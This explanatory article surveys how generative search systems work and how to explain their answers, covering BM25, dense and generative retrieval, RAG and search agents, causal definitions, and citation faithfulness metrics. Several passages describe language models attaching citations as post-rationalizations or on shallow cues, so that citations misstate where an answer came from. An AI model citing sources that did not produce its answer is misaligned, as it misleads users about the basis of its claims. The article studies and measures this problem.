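# Explaining why a generative search system gave its answer: causal tests, interpretability and the limits of attribution

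## How search systems changed from scoring words to generating answers

In a generative search system, a trained language model produces the result. In some designs the model receives a query and outputs the identifier of a document. In others it writes a reply in prose, usually after receiving passages that a search retrieved from several documents. Older search engines recorded which words occurred in which documents and ranked the documents with a formula, so an engineer could find out why a page came first by recomputing its score by hand. A generative system's output cannot be explained this way, because it depends on billions of learned numbers, called the model's weights, and on the text the model received.

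Most attempts to explain a particular answer start from attribution, which links all or part of the answer to sources. Attribution can mean that a source supports the answer or that it influenced the answer, but a source may support an answer the model would have given anyway, or influence one it does not support. Attribution is therefore only a partial substitute for a causal explanation, and how much of that explanation anyone can recover depends a good deal on how the system works.

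### Scoring words

Classical search uses an inverted index. For every word in a collection, the index lists the documents that contain it and usually how often it occurs in each. For the query "solar panels", the engine looks up the lists for "solar" and "panels", and a document on neither list scores zero.

To rank the documents it finds, the engine needs a formula, and for decades the standard choice has been BM25, which takes its full name, Okapi BM25, from a search system at City University in London. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) writes a document's score as a sum over the words of the query, where each word contributes

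idf × tf × (k₁ + 1) / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length)).

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and idf, inverse document frequency, is high for rare words and low for common ones. The textbook page *Okapi BM25* explains the constants k₁ and b, which an engineer sets. When k₁ is 0, only the presence of a word counts, and when it is very large, the score follows the raw count. Values between 1.2 and 2 work reasonably well. The constant b sets how much the formula corrects for document length, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1.

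Suppose a query word has an idf of 2.0 and occurs three times in a document of average length, and BM25's k₁ is set to 1.2. The length term is 1 for any value of b, so the word contributes 2.0 × 3 × 2.2 / (3 + 1.2), or about 3.14 points. Two occurrences would contribute 2.0 × 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2), or 2.75 points, so the third adds 0.39. A single occurrence contributes 2.0 points, and the total can't exceed 4.4 however often the word occurs.

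The formula fully explains why this document got this score. Every point can be traced to a word in the document, and anyone can calculate how an edit would change the score before making it. The formula does not show that the document is good or that the constants, which engineers choose by trial on test queries, were the right ones.

### From words to vectors

BM25 fails when the query and the document use different words for the same thing. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks for the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, when the useful passage describes the actor who played "the villain Sauron". The paper's remedy is dense retrieval, which compares learned vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words.

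The system has two encoders, both copies of the language model BERT. One turns the question into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for each passage. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. For example, (2, −1) and (3, 4) score 6 − 4 = 2. Each training example contains a question, a passage that answers it and several that do not, and an algorithm adjusts the encoders' weights so that the right passage scores higher than the wrong ones. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system can compute them in advance, about 21 million for the English Wikipedia cut into blocks of 100 words.

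Karpukhin and colleagues tested their retriever on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. Its top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on another collection, SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in view and reused its words.

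A dense score is as exact as a BM25 score, and anyone can check it by adding up the 768 products. But the coordinates don't correspond to individual words, because training gives each one whatever role reduces the error. To find out which word contributed most to a passage's rank, an engineer has to experiment, for instance by deleting a word, encoding the passage again and comparing the scores.

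### The parts of a transformer

BERT is a transformer, and so is nearly every language model in the systems that followed. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

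Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Attention brings in information from other positions by giving each a weight and adding the weighted mixture of their contents. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, a simple kind of neural network, transform the information already at each position, one position at a time.

After its last layer, a model that generates text takes the vector at the last position and computes its dot product with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. These products, called logits, are the raw scores of the possible next tokens. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

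Some transformers, such as Google's T5 models, have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The decoder gets information about the input through cross-attention, which is attention from the decoder to the encoder. Most chat models have only a decoder. They process the prompt and reply as one sequence, so information from the prompt reaches the reply through ordinary attention.

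Because every component adds its output to the same stream, a researcher can measure what one component contributed to a logit, or overwrite that contribution and see whether the result changes. But later components react to earlier ones, so the separate contributions do not explain the result the way the separate words explain a BM25 score.

### Naming documents from the weights

Dense retrieval still uses an index of vectors. *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2022) replaced the separate index with a trained T5 model, the Differentiable Search Index (DSI), which takes in a query and directly outputs the identifier of a relevant document. This approach is called generative retrieval.

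DSI learns from two kinds of example. In indexing examples, the model receives the opening of a document (32 tokens in the main experiments) and must output the document's identifier. In retrieval examples, it receives a question and must output the identifier of the Wikipedia article that answers it. Training on both at once worked much better than training on one and then the other, and a ratio of 32 indexing examples to each retrieval example worked well. When Tay and colleagues left out the indexing examples, the model put the right document first 0% of the time, because it had not learned which text each identifier stood for.

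The form of the identifier also matters. The simplest is an atomic identifier, a new token added to the vocabulary for each document. The model computes one logit per document, and sorting the documents by logit gives the ranking. *Generative Retrieval as Dense Retrieval* (Nguyen and Yates, 2023) points out that each logit is a dot product between the model's final vector and a learned vector for the document, which is exactly the form of a dense retrieval score.

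A dense retriever computes a document's vector from its text, while DSI starts with a random vector and adjusts it during training. To find out which sentence got a document retrieved by a dense retriever, an engineer can delete a sentence, encode the document again and compare scores. This test doesn't work on DSI, because DSI doesn't use the document's text after training. The engineer would have to retrain the model on the altered document, and retraining may change other things too.

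Atomic identifiers become unwieldy in large collections, since each document adds a token to the vocabulary. The alternative is an identifier of several tokens. Tay and colleagues sorted the documents into ten clusters by similarity of content, sorted each cluster into ten again, and went on until no cluster held more than 100 documents. A document's identifier is its path through these clusters, so documents on similar subjects begin with the same digits. The probability of an identifier, in the notation of *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026), is a product with one factor for each token:

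P(z₁, z₂, … | query) = P(z₁ | query) × P(z₂ | query, z₁) × …

Computing this for every document would take too long, so the system uses beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable beginnings at each step and drops the rest. Dropping a beginning removes every document that shares it. Suppose the first token is 3 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4. The best document under 3 then gets 0.3 for its second token, and the best one under 7 gets 0.9. Their full probabilities are 0.18 and 0.36, so the document under 7 should rank first, but a search that keeps only one beginning has already dropped it. Keeping more beginnings makes this error rarer but doesn't rule it out. An engineer can compute the dropped document's probability afterwards, but the search never used it. The document is missing because the search chose another cluster before the model had distinguished the document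 from others in its own cluster.

With the largest T5 model and clustered identifiers, DSI put the right document first for 40.4% of questions in a collection of about 228,000 documents, against 24.3% for a dense retriever of the same size and 11.6% for BM25. Nguyen and Yates later tuned BM25 on their own version of the same data and got 46%, and a small dense retriever reached 64.5%, close to the 65.9% of NCI, a generative retriever that came after DSI. The two versions of the data differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a large part of DSI's early lead probably came from weak baselines. Nguyen and Yates also stress that it is hard to add documents to a system whose index is its weights. These models are interesting for explanation because everything about the collection sits in one network, and researchers have begun to trace how that network turns a query into an identifier.

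### Writing answers from documents and from memory

Users who ask a question generally want an answer, not a document identifier. The dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues passed the passages it found to a second model, the reader, which selected a stretch of text from one of them as the answer. Such a reader can be wrong, but its answer always appears word for word at a specific place in a retrieved passage.

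Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives up this guarantee in exchange for fluent, flexible answers. Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. A retriever, which may use BM25, dense vectors or both, returns, say, five passages. Software pastes them into the language model's prompt along with the question. The whole prompt is the model's context. The model then writes the reply token by token.

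Suppose that the reply is "1932" and that one of the passages gives that year. The model may have copied the year from the passage through attention. It may also have produced the year from parametric memory, which is what it can state from its trained weights without reading any document, because the date appears often in its training data. Someone checking the answer wants to know which source supplied the fact, but the reply looks the same either way, since both routes produce the same token with a high logit. The two sources are also not fully separate, because the model needs its weights to read the passage.

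Developers use prompts to try to stop models from answering from memory. The prompt in *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) tells the model that reads the documents to use only information found in them, and to reply "No helpful information found" if they contain nothing relevant. This probably helps, but the architecture doesn't enforce the instruction, because it doesn't separate the weights that store facts from the weights used to process the documents.

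A search agent is a language model that runs several searches in turn before it answers. In *Agentic-R* (2026), the model writes its reasoning about what information is still missing, then writes a query. A retriever adds passages to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model determines that it has enough information to answer. *SmartSearch* (2026) represents the whole run as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, in which each step depends on all the earlier ones.

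An agent's answer can draw on the model's memory in more ways than a simple RAG system's answer can. The model writes its first query before it has read any documents, so that query can only come from the question and the model's weights. If asked which river flows through Shakespeare's birthplace, an agent may first search for the river at Stratford-upon-Avon. The documents then supply the river, but the birthplace, on which the answer equally depends, came from memory and has no source in the record. The agent may also skip the search. The instructions in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) require the model to base its answer strictly on what it retrieves, but they also tell it to call the search function "if you need more context", so the model can choose not to search.

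A passage that the agent read in the first round may have shaped its query in the third, and therefore which pages it found, without being listed as a source for the final answer. But an agent also leaves a log of its queries and results, which is a fuller record than a single pass through a model provides.

### "Rethinking Search" and the reply to it

A year before DSI, four researchers at Google argued for putting all of search inside one model. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) observed that search engines had for decades built an index, fetched candidates from it and ranked them. It proposed replacing all three stages with a single model, so that training the model would replace indexing and running it would replace retrieval and ranking. A footnote calls the paper a research proposal and not the roadmap for any Google product.

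"Rethinking Search" called the language models of the time "dilettantes". They learn which words go together but not which documents the words came from, so they can write a plausible answer but cannot cite sources for it. The paper proposed also teaching a model the links between words and document identifiers, in the hope that it could answer a question about the benefits and risks of red wine with a reference for each assertion, much like a good encyclopedia article.

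Metzler and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would make search systems less transparent. In Section 3.12 of the paper, they note that designers understand how classical word-based systems work, can often predict how a query will turn out, and can fix a bad result by adding a rule. Neural networks lack this transparency, and even after someone has found a fault, it is often unclear what to adjust. The search engines of 2021 had already lost some transparency because, according to the paper, they passed the first candidates through one or more stages of ranking models, many of them neural. The proposal would also remove the stage that engineers could still understand.

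A search system can have an ordinary language model write the answer and a separate step add references. This is easier to build than a model that does both together, but Metzler and colleagues warn that it may lead to "incongruous outputs" because the writing and citing processes are disjoint. They expected the joint model to give better results. It would still not guarantee citation faithfulness, which requires that the cited document both support the statement and have helped produce it.

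*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) rejected the proposal on technical and conceptual grounds. One technical argument was that language models only manipulate the form of language, so expecting them to do arithmetic or reason about time is a category error. Later models do arithmetic well, so that part of the objection has not held up.

Shah and Bender imagine someone who faces eviction and asks who can help. The available pages come from government offices, charities and predatory firms. A generative model might blend text from any of them and then generate a link to one or more, and nothing in the design ensures "a solid, reliable link" between the text and the page. In another of their examples, a user asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse and gets a number from one page, or from no page at all, beside a link to a different page. A list of results would at least have shown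 the user that several organisations offer such a service and that each serves its own patients. In their view, a single blended answer makes people unable to judge where information comes from.

Both papers argue a position and report no experiments. They agree about citations more than their tone suggests, since both hold that a reference added to finished text may have little to do with how the text was produced. They disagree about whether better training could fix this and whether people should want such a system at all.

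### The designs in use in 2026

A single generative model has not replaced the search engine, but generative retrieval is used commercially, mostly where the result is an item rather than a written answer. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) lists OneRec for video recommendation, OneSearch for searching in online shops, and GR4AD and GPR for advertising. *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a paper on deploying generative retrieval for podcast discovery at Spotify. These systems mostly use identifiers of several tokens. *WeSearch* (2026), which presents a retrieval framework for search in the messaging app WeChat, argues that such identifiers assume each document fits on a single path through the clusters. A page that belongs under two subjects therefore has to go under one, and a query about the other may not find it.

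For questions that call for a written answer, the usual designs are RAG and the search agent. Consumer products such as ChatGPT search and Google's AI Mode work this way, fetching web pages and writing a reply with links. These systems therefore still search an index, often with BM25 or something like it in the first stage. An engineer with access to the system can still work out why a page entered the context, but it is much harder to establish how the model then used the page.

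## Deciding what the explanation has to establish

Someone who asks whether a search system used a page may want to know whether the answer would have been different without the page, or whether the model took the answer from it. These questions have different answers when a model copies a year from a page but would have given the same year from memory. An experiment can only settle a question more precise than whether the page was used, so anyone explaining an answer first has to decide what the explanation should establish.

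### Three meanings of "causal"

In one sense, an explanation is causal if it identifies which inputs changed the answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define influence in this sense, where part of a prompt influenced a reply if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. They measure the effect as a drop in the probability of the original reply. This requires the model's probabilities but no knowledge of how the model produces the reply from the prompt.

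An explanation can also be causal because it identifies the internal steps that produced the answer. Suppose that deleting a page about the Sydney Harbour Bridge makes the reply "1932" much less likely. The model may have copied the year from the page, or the page may not give the year but its description of the opening ceremony made the model more likely to recall the date from its weights. The deletion could have the same effect either way. *How Do LLMs Cite?*, a paper from a 2026 information retrieval conference, argues that observing inputs and outputs is not enough to understand whether citations reflect the real source of a statement. It therefore traces the internal steps that lead one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to attach a citation, and finds that they rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the document mention the same thing.

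"Causal" can also describe the subject of an answer, as in tests of whether a system reasons soundly about cause and effect in the world. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave language models simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. A model could run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. It passed if the repair achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the model's account of the causes was largely right. The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, passed in 43% of cases and the worst in none. On separate questions that told the models which relationship to check, several scored above 95%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62%.

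A high score on such a test would not show where a particular answer came from. A search system might attribute a rise in coffee prices to a frost in Brazil that reduced the harvest. That argument could be sound economics whether the model copied it from one page, assembled it from several or recalled it from training. If the model instead copied a bad argument word for word from a page, the answer would be easy to trace even though its reasoning was wrong.

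The same goes for the reasons a model gives for its own choices. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested language models in an experiment on affordable housing and found that between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices changed when the prompt asked for a rationale before the answer. A rationale could be coherent and agree with the final choice even though the request for it had changed that choice.

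### Faithful and plausible explanations

Interpretability is the study of how trained models produce their outputs, in terms that people can understand. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey by Anand, Lyu and colleagues, distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single query, from global ones, which hold across all queries. It also separates post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, from systems that are interpretable by design. BM25 is interpretable by design because its formula explains how it scores a document. According to the survey, most neural systems described as interpretable by design are only partly so. Some select a few sentences from each document and rank the document on those alone, so the user can see what text the ranker received but not how it arrived at the score.

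An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. It can be plausible, meaning that it convinces readers, without being faithful. For example, if a system ranks a hospital's page first and its generated explanation is that hospitals are reliable sources, most people will accept this, even if the page ranked first because it repeated the words of the query.

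Anand and colleagues found that a surprising number of papers claimed their methods were interpretable based on anecdotal tests, in which researchers show people some explanations and typically ask whether they are good. Such a test measures plausibility. A stricter test measures fidelity, which is how closely someone can reproduce the model's decisions from the explanation. Even an explanation with high fidelity can be false. Suppose that a ranker places long pages higher and that the newer pages in a collection happen to be longer. The explanation "it ranks new pages higher because they are new" would then predict most rankings correctly. To discover the error, a researcher would have to change a page's length without changing its date.

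### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A causal diagram shows which parts of a system directly affect which others. In a simple RAG system, arrows run from the question and the index to the retrieved context. Further arrows run from the question, the context and the weights to the answer. The same diagram as a pair of equations is:

context = retrieve(question, index)

answer = generate(question, context, weights, chance)

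"Chance" stands for the random numbers the system uses to pick tokens. Since no arrow runs directly from the index to the answer, a page in the index can affect the answer only by entering the context. In a search agent, an arrow also runs from the weights to the context, because the model writes its own queries. In DSI, arrows run from the question and the weights directly to a document identifier.

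Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three levels, known as the ladder of causation. The lowest is association, or what tends to occur together. Suppose an engineer finds in a system's logs that the system answers correctly 76% of the time when the context contains a supporting page and 29% of the time when it doesn't. The pages could still be useless, because famous facts appear on many websites, which makes them both easy for a retriever to find and likely to have been learned by the model in training.

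A model can be more accurate when the retriever finds a supporting page even if the page has no effect on its answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of 500 questions about famous facts and 20% of 500 questions about obscure ones, whatever is in the context. The retriever finds a supporting page for 450 of the famous questions and 150 of the obscure ones. Of these 600, the model gets about 458 right, or 76%. Of the other 400, it gets about 118 right, or 29%. The whole gap comes from the different mix of famous and obscure questions in the two groups.

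The next level is intervention, changing one part of the system on purpose. Pearl's notation marks an intervention with "do". P(answer | page present) is the probability of the answer among runs in which the retriever happened to find the page, while P(answer | do(page present)) is the probability when an engineer puts the page there. The engineer's action replaces the retrieval equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equation unchanged. In the example with famous and obscure facts, the engineer would have found that adding or removing the page made no difference to the answer.

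The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that counterfactual outcomes are by definition unobservable. If a patient took a drug, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that neural networks are easier to study because researchers control the whole computation and can rerun it with one value changed. Rerunning a deployed search system this way requires a record of the model version, the prompt and the random numbers, which outsiders rarely have.

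Researchers also use the ladder to test models on causal questions about the world. *METER* (2026) contains 4,145 contexts, each with three multiple-choice questions, one per level, although even the lowest level requires the model to tell causes from associations. A model could answer all of these questions correctly without anyone knowing how it did so.

### Deleting a page from the prompt or from the index

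Suppose a system retrieves five pages, including one called A, and gives a certain answer with probability 0.80. An engineer deletes A from the prompt and leaves the other four pages in place. The probability falls to 0.20, so the effect of A is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The engineer then restores the prompt and deletes A from the index instead. The retriever runs again and replaces A with a near-copy from a site that republished the text. The probability is now 0.78, so the effect of A is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02.

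Both figures are correct. If the publisher of A wants to know how much taking the page down would change what the system tells people, the answer is 0.02. If an auditor wants to know how much the model depended on the text in front of it, 0.60 is the better figure. A report that "page A had an effect of 0.60" needs to name the intervention and state what replaced the page, if anything, because deleting a page shortens the prompt, and substituting an irrelevant page of the same length might give a different result. The remaining 0.20 does not measure the model's memory, since the other four pages may also contain the answer.

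Even when the report names the intervention, an effect of 0.60 isn't enough to tell whether A made the difference in a particular run. Suppose an engineer runs the system with 100 different sets of random numbers, using each set once with A in the prompt and once without. The system gives the answer in 80 of the runs with A and 20 of the runs without it. If the 20 sets that produce the answer without A also produce it with A, then 60 of the 80 answers given with A (75%) depended on it. If none of those 20 sets produce the answer with A, all 80 did. The two probabilities alone therefore only narrow the share to between 75% and 100%, and where it falls depends on how the system turns random numbers into tokens. An engineer who saved the random numbers from a particular run can repeat it without A to check whether the answer depended on A.

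With a search agent, an engineer also has to choose between measuring a page's total effect on the final answer and measuring only its direct effect. To measure the total effect, the engineer deletes the page from the first round of results and lets the agent continue, since its later queries may change and lead it to different pages. Replaying the later results from the log instead measures only the direct effect.

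To know whether an early page affected an agent's answer, an engineer has to test the page's effect on the answer directly, because tracing causes through the log one step at a time can mislead. Mueller retells a story from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking and ducked because of the boulder, yet the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, suppose an agent reads a page with a wrong date, runs another search to check it and finds the right date. The final answer depended on the second search, and the second search depended on the bad page, but without the bad page the agent might have found the right date on its first try.

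### When a citation is faithful

A citation suggests to the reader that the answer came from the cited page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, set three conditions for this to be true. The document must be among those the model received as context, it must support the claim, and it must have had a causal impact on the claim. A citation that meets the first two is correct, but it must also meet the third to be faithful.

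The definition refers to the claim behind a statement because models often attach citations to single words. In one example, a model answers a question about the biggest penguin and puts a citation after "tallest". The word alone is not a claim that a document could support. The claim behind it is that the Emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. An earlier version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), applied the conditions to the statement itself.

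Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with a question about the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and cites two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and Document 2 that Berlin has the best nightlife. The citation of Document 2 is incorrect because it mentions Berlin but doesn't support the claim. The citation of Document 1 is correct, and it is also faithful if the model took the answer from that document. But the model may have recalled Berlin from its parametric memory and then looked for a document that supported it. In that case the citation is a post-rationalization, although the reader sees the same answer and citation.

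The page about the bridge's opening ceremony never gave the year, so citing it would fail the second condition even if the page had influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues include such a case among their scenarios. The 2024 version of their paper suggests that a faithful model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

The definition's weak point is the phrase "causal impact", which the researchers acknowledge is somewhat abstract. They also offer two concrete requirements that any faithful citation should meet. One is that adding irrelevant documents to the context should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. When they tested this requirement, they judged up to 57% of citations in one setting unfaithful.

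The other requirement is that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different answer or reach the same answer by a different process, for example by using another document or its memory. Reaching the same answer differently is reasonable, because a person who finds an error in one book may get the right fact from another. But it means that an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the document all along or relied on it and switched to memory after the change. Wallat and colleagues did not test this requirement because they considered current methods for analysing a model's internal process insufficient.

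### When the model knows the fact and also reads it

Almost any capable language model can name the capital of Germany from its training alone. If it also reads Document 1, it has two sources for the answer, either of which would be enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is probably common in search, because the facts easiest to find online are also the ones a model is most likely to have learned.

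The simplest test of a cause is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. One event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Deleting Document 1 from the prompt does not change the answer, "Berlin". The answer would also stay the same if engineers could erase the fact from the model's weights and leave the document in place. By this test, neither the document nor the model's memory caused the answer, although removing both would have changed it.

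Measuring probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes can still understate a source's influence. Suppose the influences of the document and the model's memory add up in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Berlin" divided by the probability of everything else. The log-odds are −4 with neither source, and each source adds 8. The probability of "Berlin" is then about 0.02 with neither source, 0.98 with one and 0.99999 with both. Removing the document when both are present lowers the probability by less than 0.02, which looks negligible, but it lowers the log-odds by 8, as much as it would if the model had no memory of the fact. Mueller notes that the effects of components in a neural network often add up in this way, which makes the components possible to find. He also reports that, as of 2024, nobody had shown truly redundant components acting at the same time in a large language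 model. But researchers had found backup components that take over only when another one fails, and their effects don't add up in this way.

In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl proposed a more permissive definition of actual causation, which concerns particular events rather than general patterns such as smoking causing cancer. Both the cause and the outcome must have occurred. The outcome must also depend on the cause under some contingency, which can be a situation that never arose. The contingency must not disturb the process by which the cause worked, so restoring the cause must bring the outcome back even when only part of the contingency holds. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" can't be the cause of a fire if dropping the match was enough.

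In their example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. The forest would have burned without the first arsonist. But if the second had done nothing, the fire would have depended entirely on the first, so the first match is a cause. The second match is a cause for the same reason. In the Berlin case, the document is a cause because the answer would depend on it if the model had no memory of the fact, and memory is a cause because the answer would depend on it if the document were missing.

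*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later restricted the contingencies, so that an analyst may hold other parts of the situation fixed only at the values they actually had. The model did have a memory of the fact, so the analyst can't assume that memory away. Under this rule, the document and the memory together caused the answer, and each is only part of the cause.

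Both definitions also handle preemption, in which one cause acts before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The but-for test fails again because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's is not.

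The near-copy of page A was in Billy's position, because it would have supplied the answer if A had not already been in the context. Deleting A from the index lets the near-copy in, so the effect was only 0.02. When A is deleted from the prompt instead, the near-copy stays out, as it did in the actual run, and the effect is 0.60. The prompt test is therefore close to what Halpern's definition requires, while the index test is a plain but-for test.

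Preemption can also happen inside the language model. Copying from the document might suppress recall, or the model might recall the answer with high confidence and use the document only to find a citation.

| Definition | Document and memory both act | Reading suppresses recall | Recall suppresses reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
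| Halpern and Pearl | Each is a cause | Only the document | Only the memory |
| Halpern | The two together are the cause | Only the document | Only the memory |

The but-for test is too strict for judging citations. It would make every citation for a well-known fact unfaithful, even one for a sentence the model had copied word for word. The 2005 definition is too lenient if the analyst considers only whether the document and the memory were present. It then counts a document as a cause whenever the document would have been enough without the memory, which is little more than checking whether the document states the fact. To do better, the analyst has to describe how the two sources interacted. Removing sources and checking the answer won't show this, because in all three columns the model answers "Berlin" unless both sources are removed.

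The verdict can also change with how finely the analyst describes the process. In Halpern's example, either lightning or a match could have started a fire. If the description distinguishes fires started by lightning alone, by the match alone and by both, then the lightning is a cause by itself and so is the match, even under the stricter definition. Halpern and Pearl see this dependence on the description as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which description fits the world better. Philosophers and computer scientists have not settled on a definition. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and Halpern admits he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

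One way around the problem is to make the model's memory and the retrieved passages disagree. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace a value, such as a year, with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the model repeats the original value, they classify the claim as coming from memory, and if it gives the false value, as coming from the context. They argue that deleting a passage cannot settle this when the evidence is redundant, because the model can produce the same value from another source and the value's probability hardly falls. Substitution forces the model to choose, but it shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, and in the original run they agreed. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model might rely on a passage and still resist a false edit to it. Their method would then attribute the claim to memory.

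## Checking that the cited source supports the claim

Abbas and colleagues could plant false values because they controlled what the model read. People outside the company that runs a search system rarely have that control, but anyone can open a cited page and see whether it supports the claim. This is the easiest check on an answer and usually the first. It tests whether a citation is correct, but not whether it is faithful.

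### How to check a citation

Suppose a system answers a question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge with "It opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes of traffic", followed by a link. The checker first splits the sentence into two claims and replaces "it" with "the Sydney Harbour Bridge" so that each claim makes sense alone. The checker then finds the relevant passage on the linked page and judges whether it entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. A page that gives the opening date but doesn't mention the lanes supports only the first claim.

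Strict entailment can be too demanding for ordinary prose. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses a looser standard, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Under this standard, a page supports a claim if a typical listener would agree with the sentence "According to this page, [claim]", whether or not the page is right.

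In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) automated the procedure for the summaries that Google places above its search results. A language model split each overview into claims, replaced the pronouns so that each claim would make sense alone, and compared every claim with the pages the overview cited. Two annotators reviewed 1,379 of these claims and found only 24 faulty ones, half of which still didn't make sense alone. But the model had also missed 273 facts in the same overviews, so these were never compared with the cited pages.

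It is often unclear how much text a citation covers. A link after two sentences may apply to both or only to the second. Liu and colleagues counted only the citations inside a sentence, while *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The second rule gives more sentences a source, but the link may not have been meant to cover all of them.

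### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. A system that cited every page on the web for every claim could have high recall, but its precision would be very low. For recall, Liu and colleagues expect a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

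Here is an answer with four claims and five citations:

| Claim | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. | A, B | A gives the year. B is about ferries. |
| It opened 41 years before the Sydney Opera House. | C, D | C gives the bridge's year, D the Opera House's. |
| Its arch spans 503 metres. | E | E gives the height but not the span. |
| It carries eight lanes of traffic. | None | – |

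The citations fully support only the first two of the four claims, so recall is 50%. Citation A counts toward precision, but B and E do not. C and D also count, because each supplies half of the evidence for a claim, and Liu and colleagues count citations that support a claim only in combination. Three of the five citations therefore count, so precision is 60%.

The same answer scores differently under the rules in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which give a citation 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial support. To save money, the researchers judged only the first page cited for each sentence. A therefore earns 1 point, C earns 0.5 and E earns nothing. Precision is 1.5/3, or 50%, and recall is 1.5/4, or 37.5%. Readers should not compare rates from different studies without checking the scoring rules.

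Researchers began to measure these rates on a large scale in 2023. ALCE, a benchmark from that year, scores citations automatically with an entailment model, but over a fixed collection of documents. Liu and colleagues instead put 1,450 queries to four live search engines and had people judge the answers. On average, 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Bing Chat did best on the second measure, with 89.5%, partly because it copied from its sources whether or not they were relevant. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Readers found its answers the least useful of the four.

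### Human and automated judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues paid people $1.00 to evaluate each answer with citations, which took about four minutes. At that pace, evaluating the 7,491 overviews that Xu and colleagues checked would have taken about 500 hours.

People also disagree with one another. Thakur and colleagues collected about 11,000 human judgments of answers from 45 research systems and compared them with GPT-4o's labels on a three-level scale. The labels matched in 56% of cases when people worked from scratch and 72% when they saw GPT-4o's label first, perhaps because it swayed them. In the cases judged from scratch, people found no support 35% of the time and GPT-4o 18% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o was too lenient. But when another person re-examined 537 cases, the new labels agreed better with GPT-4o's than with the first person's, though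 poorly with both. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the first person.

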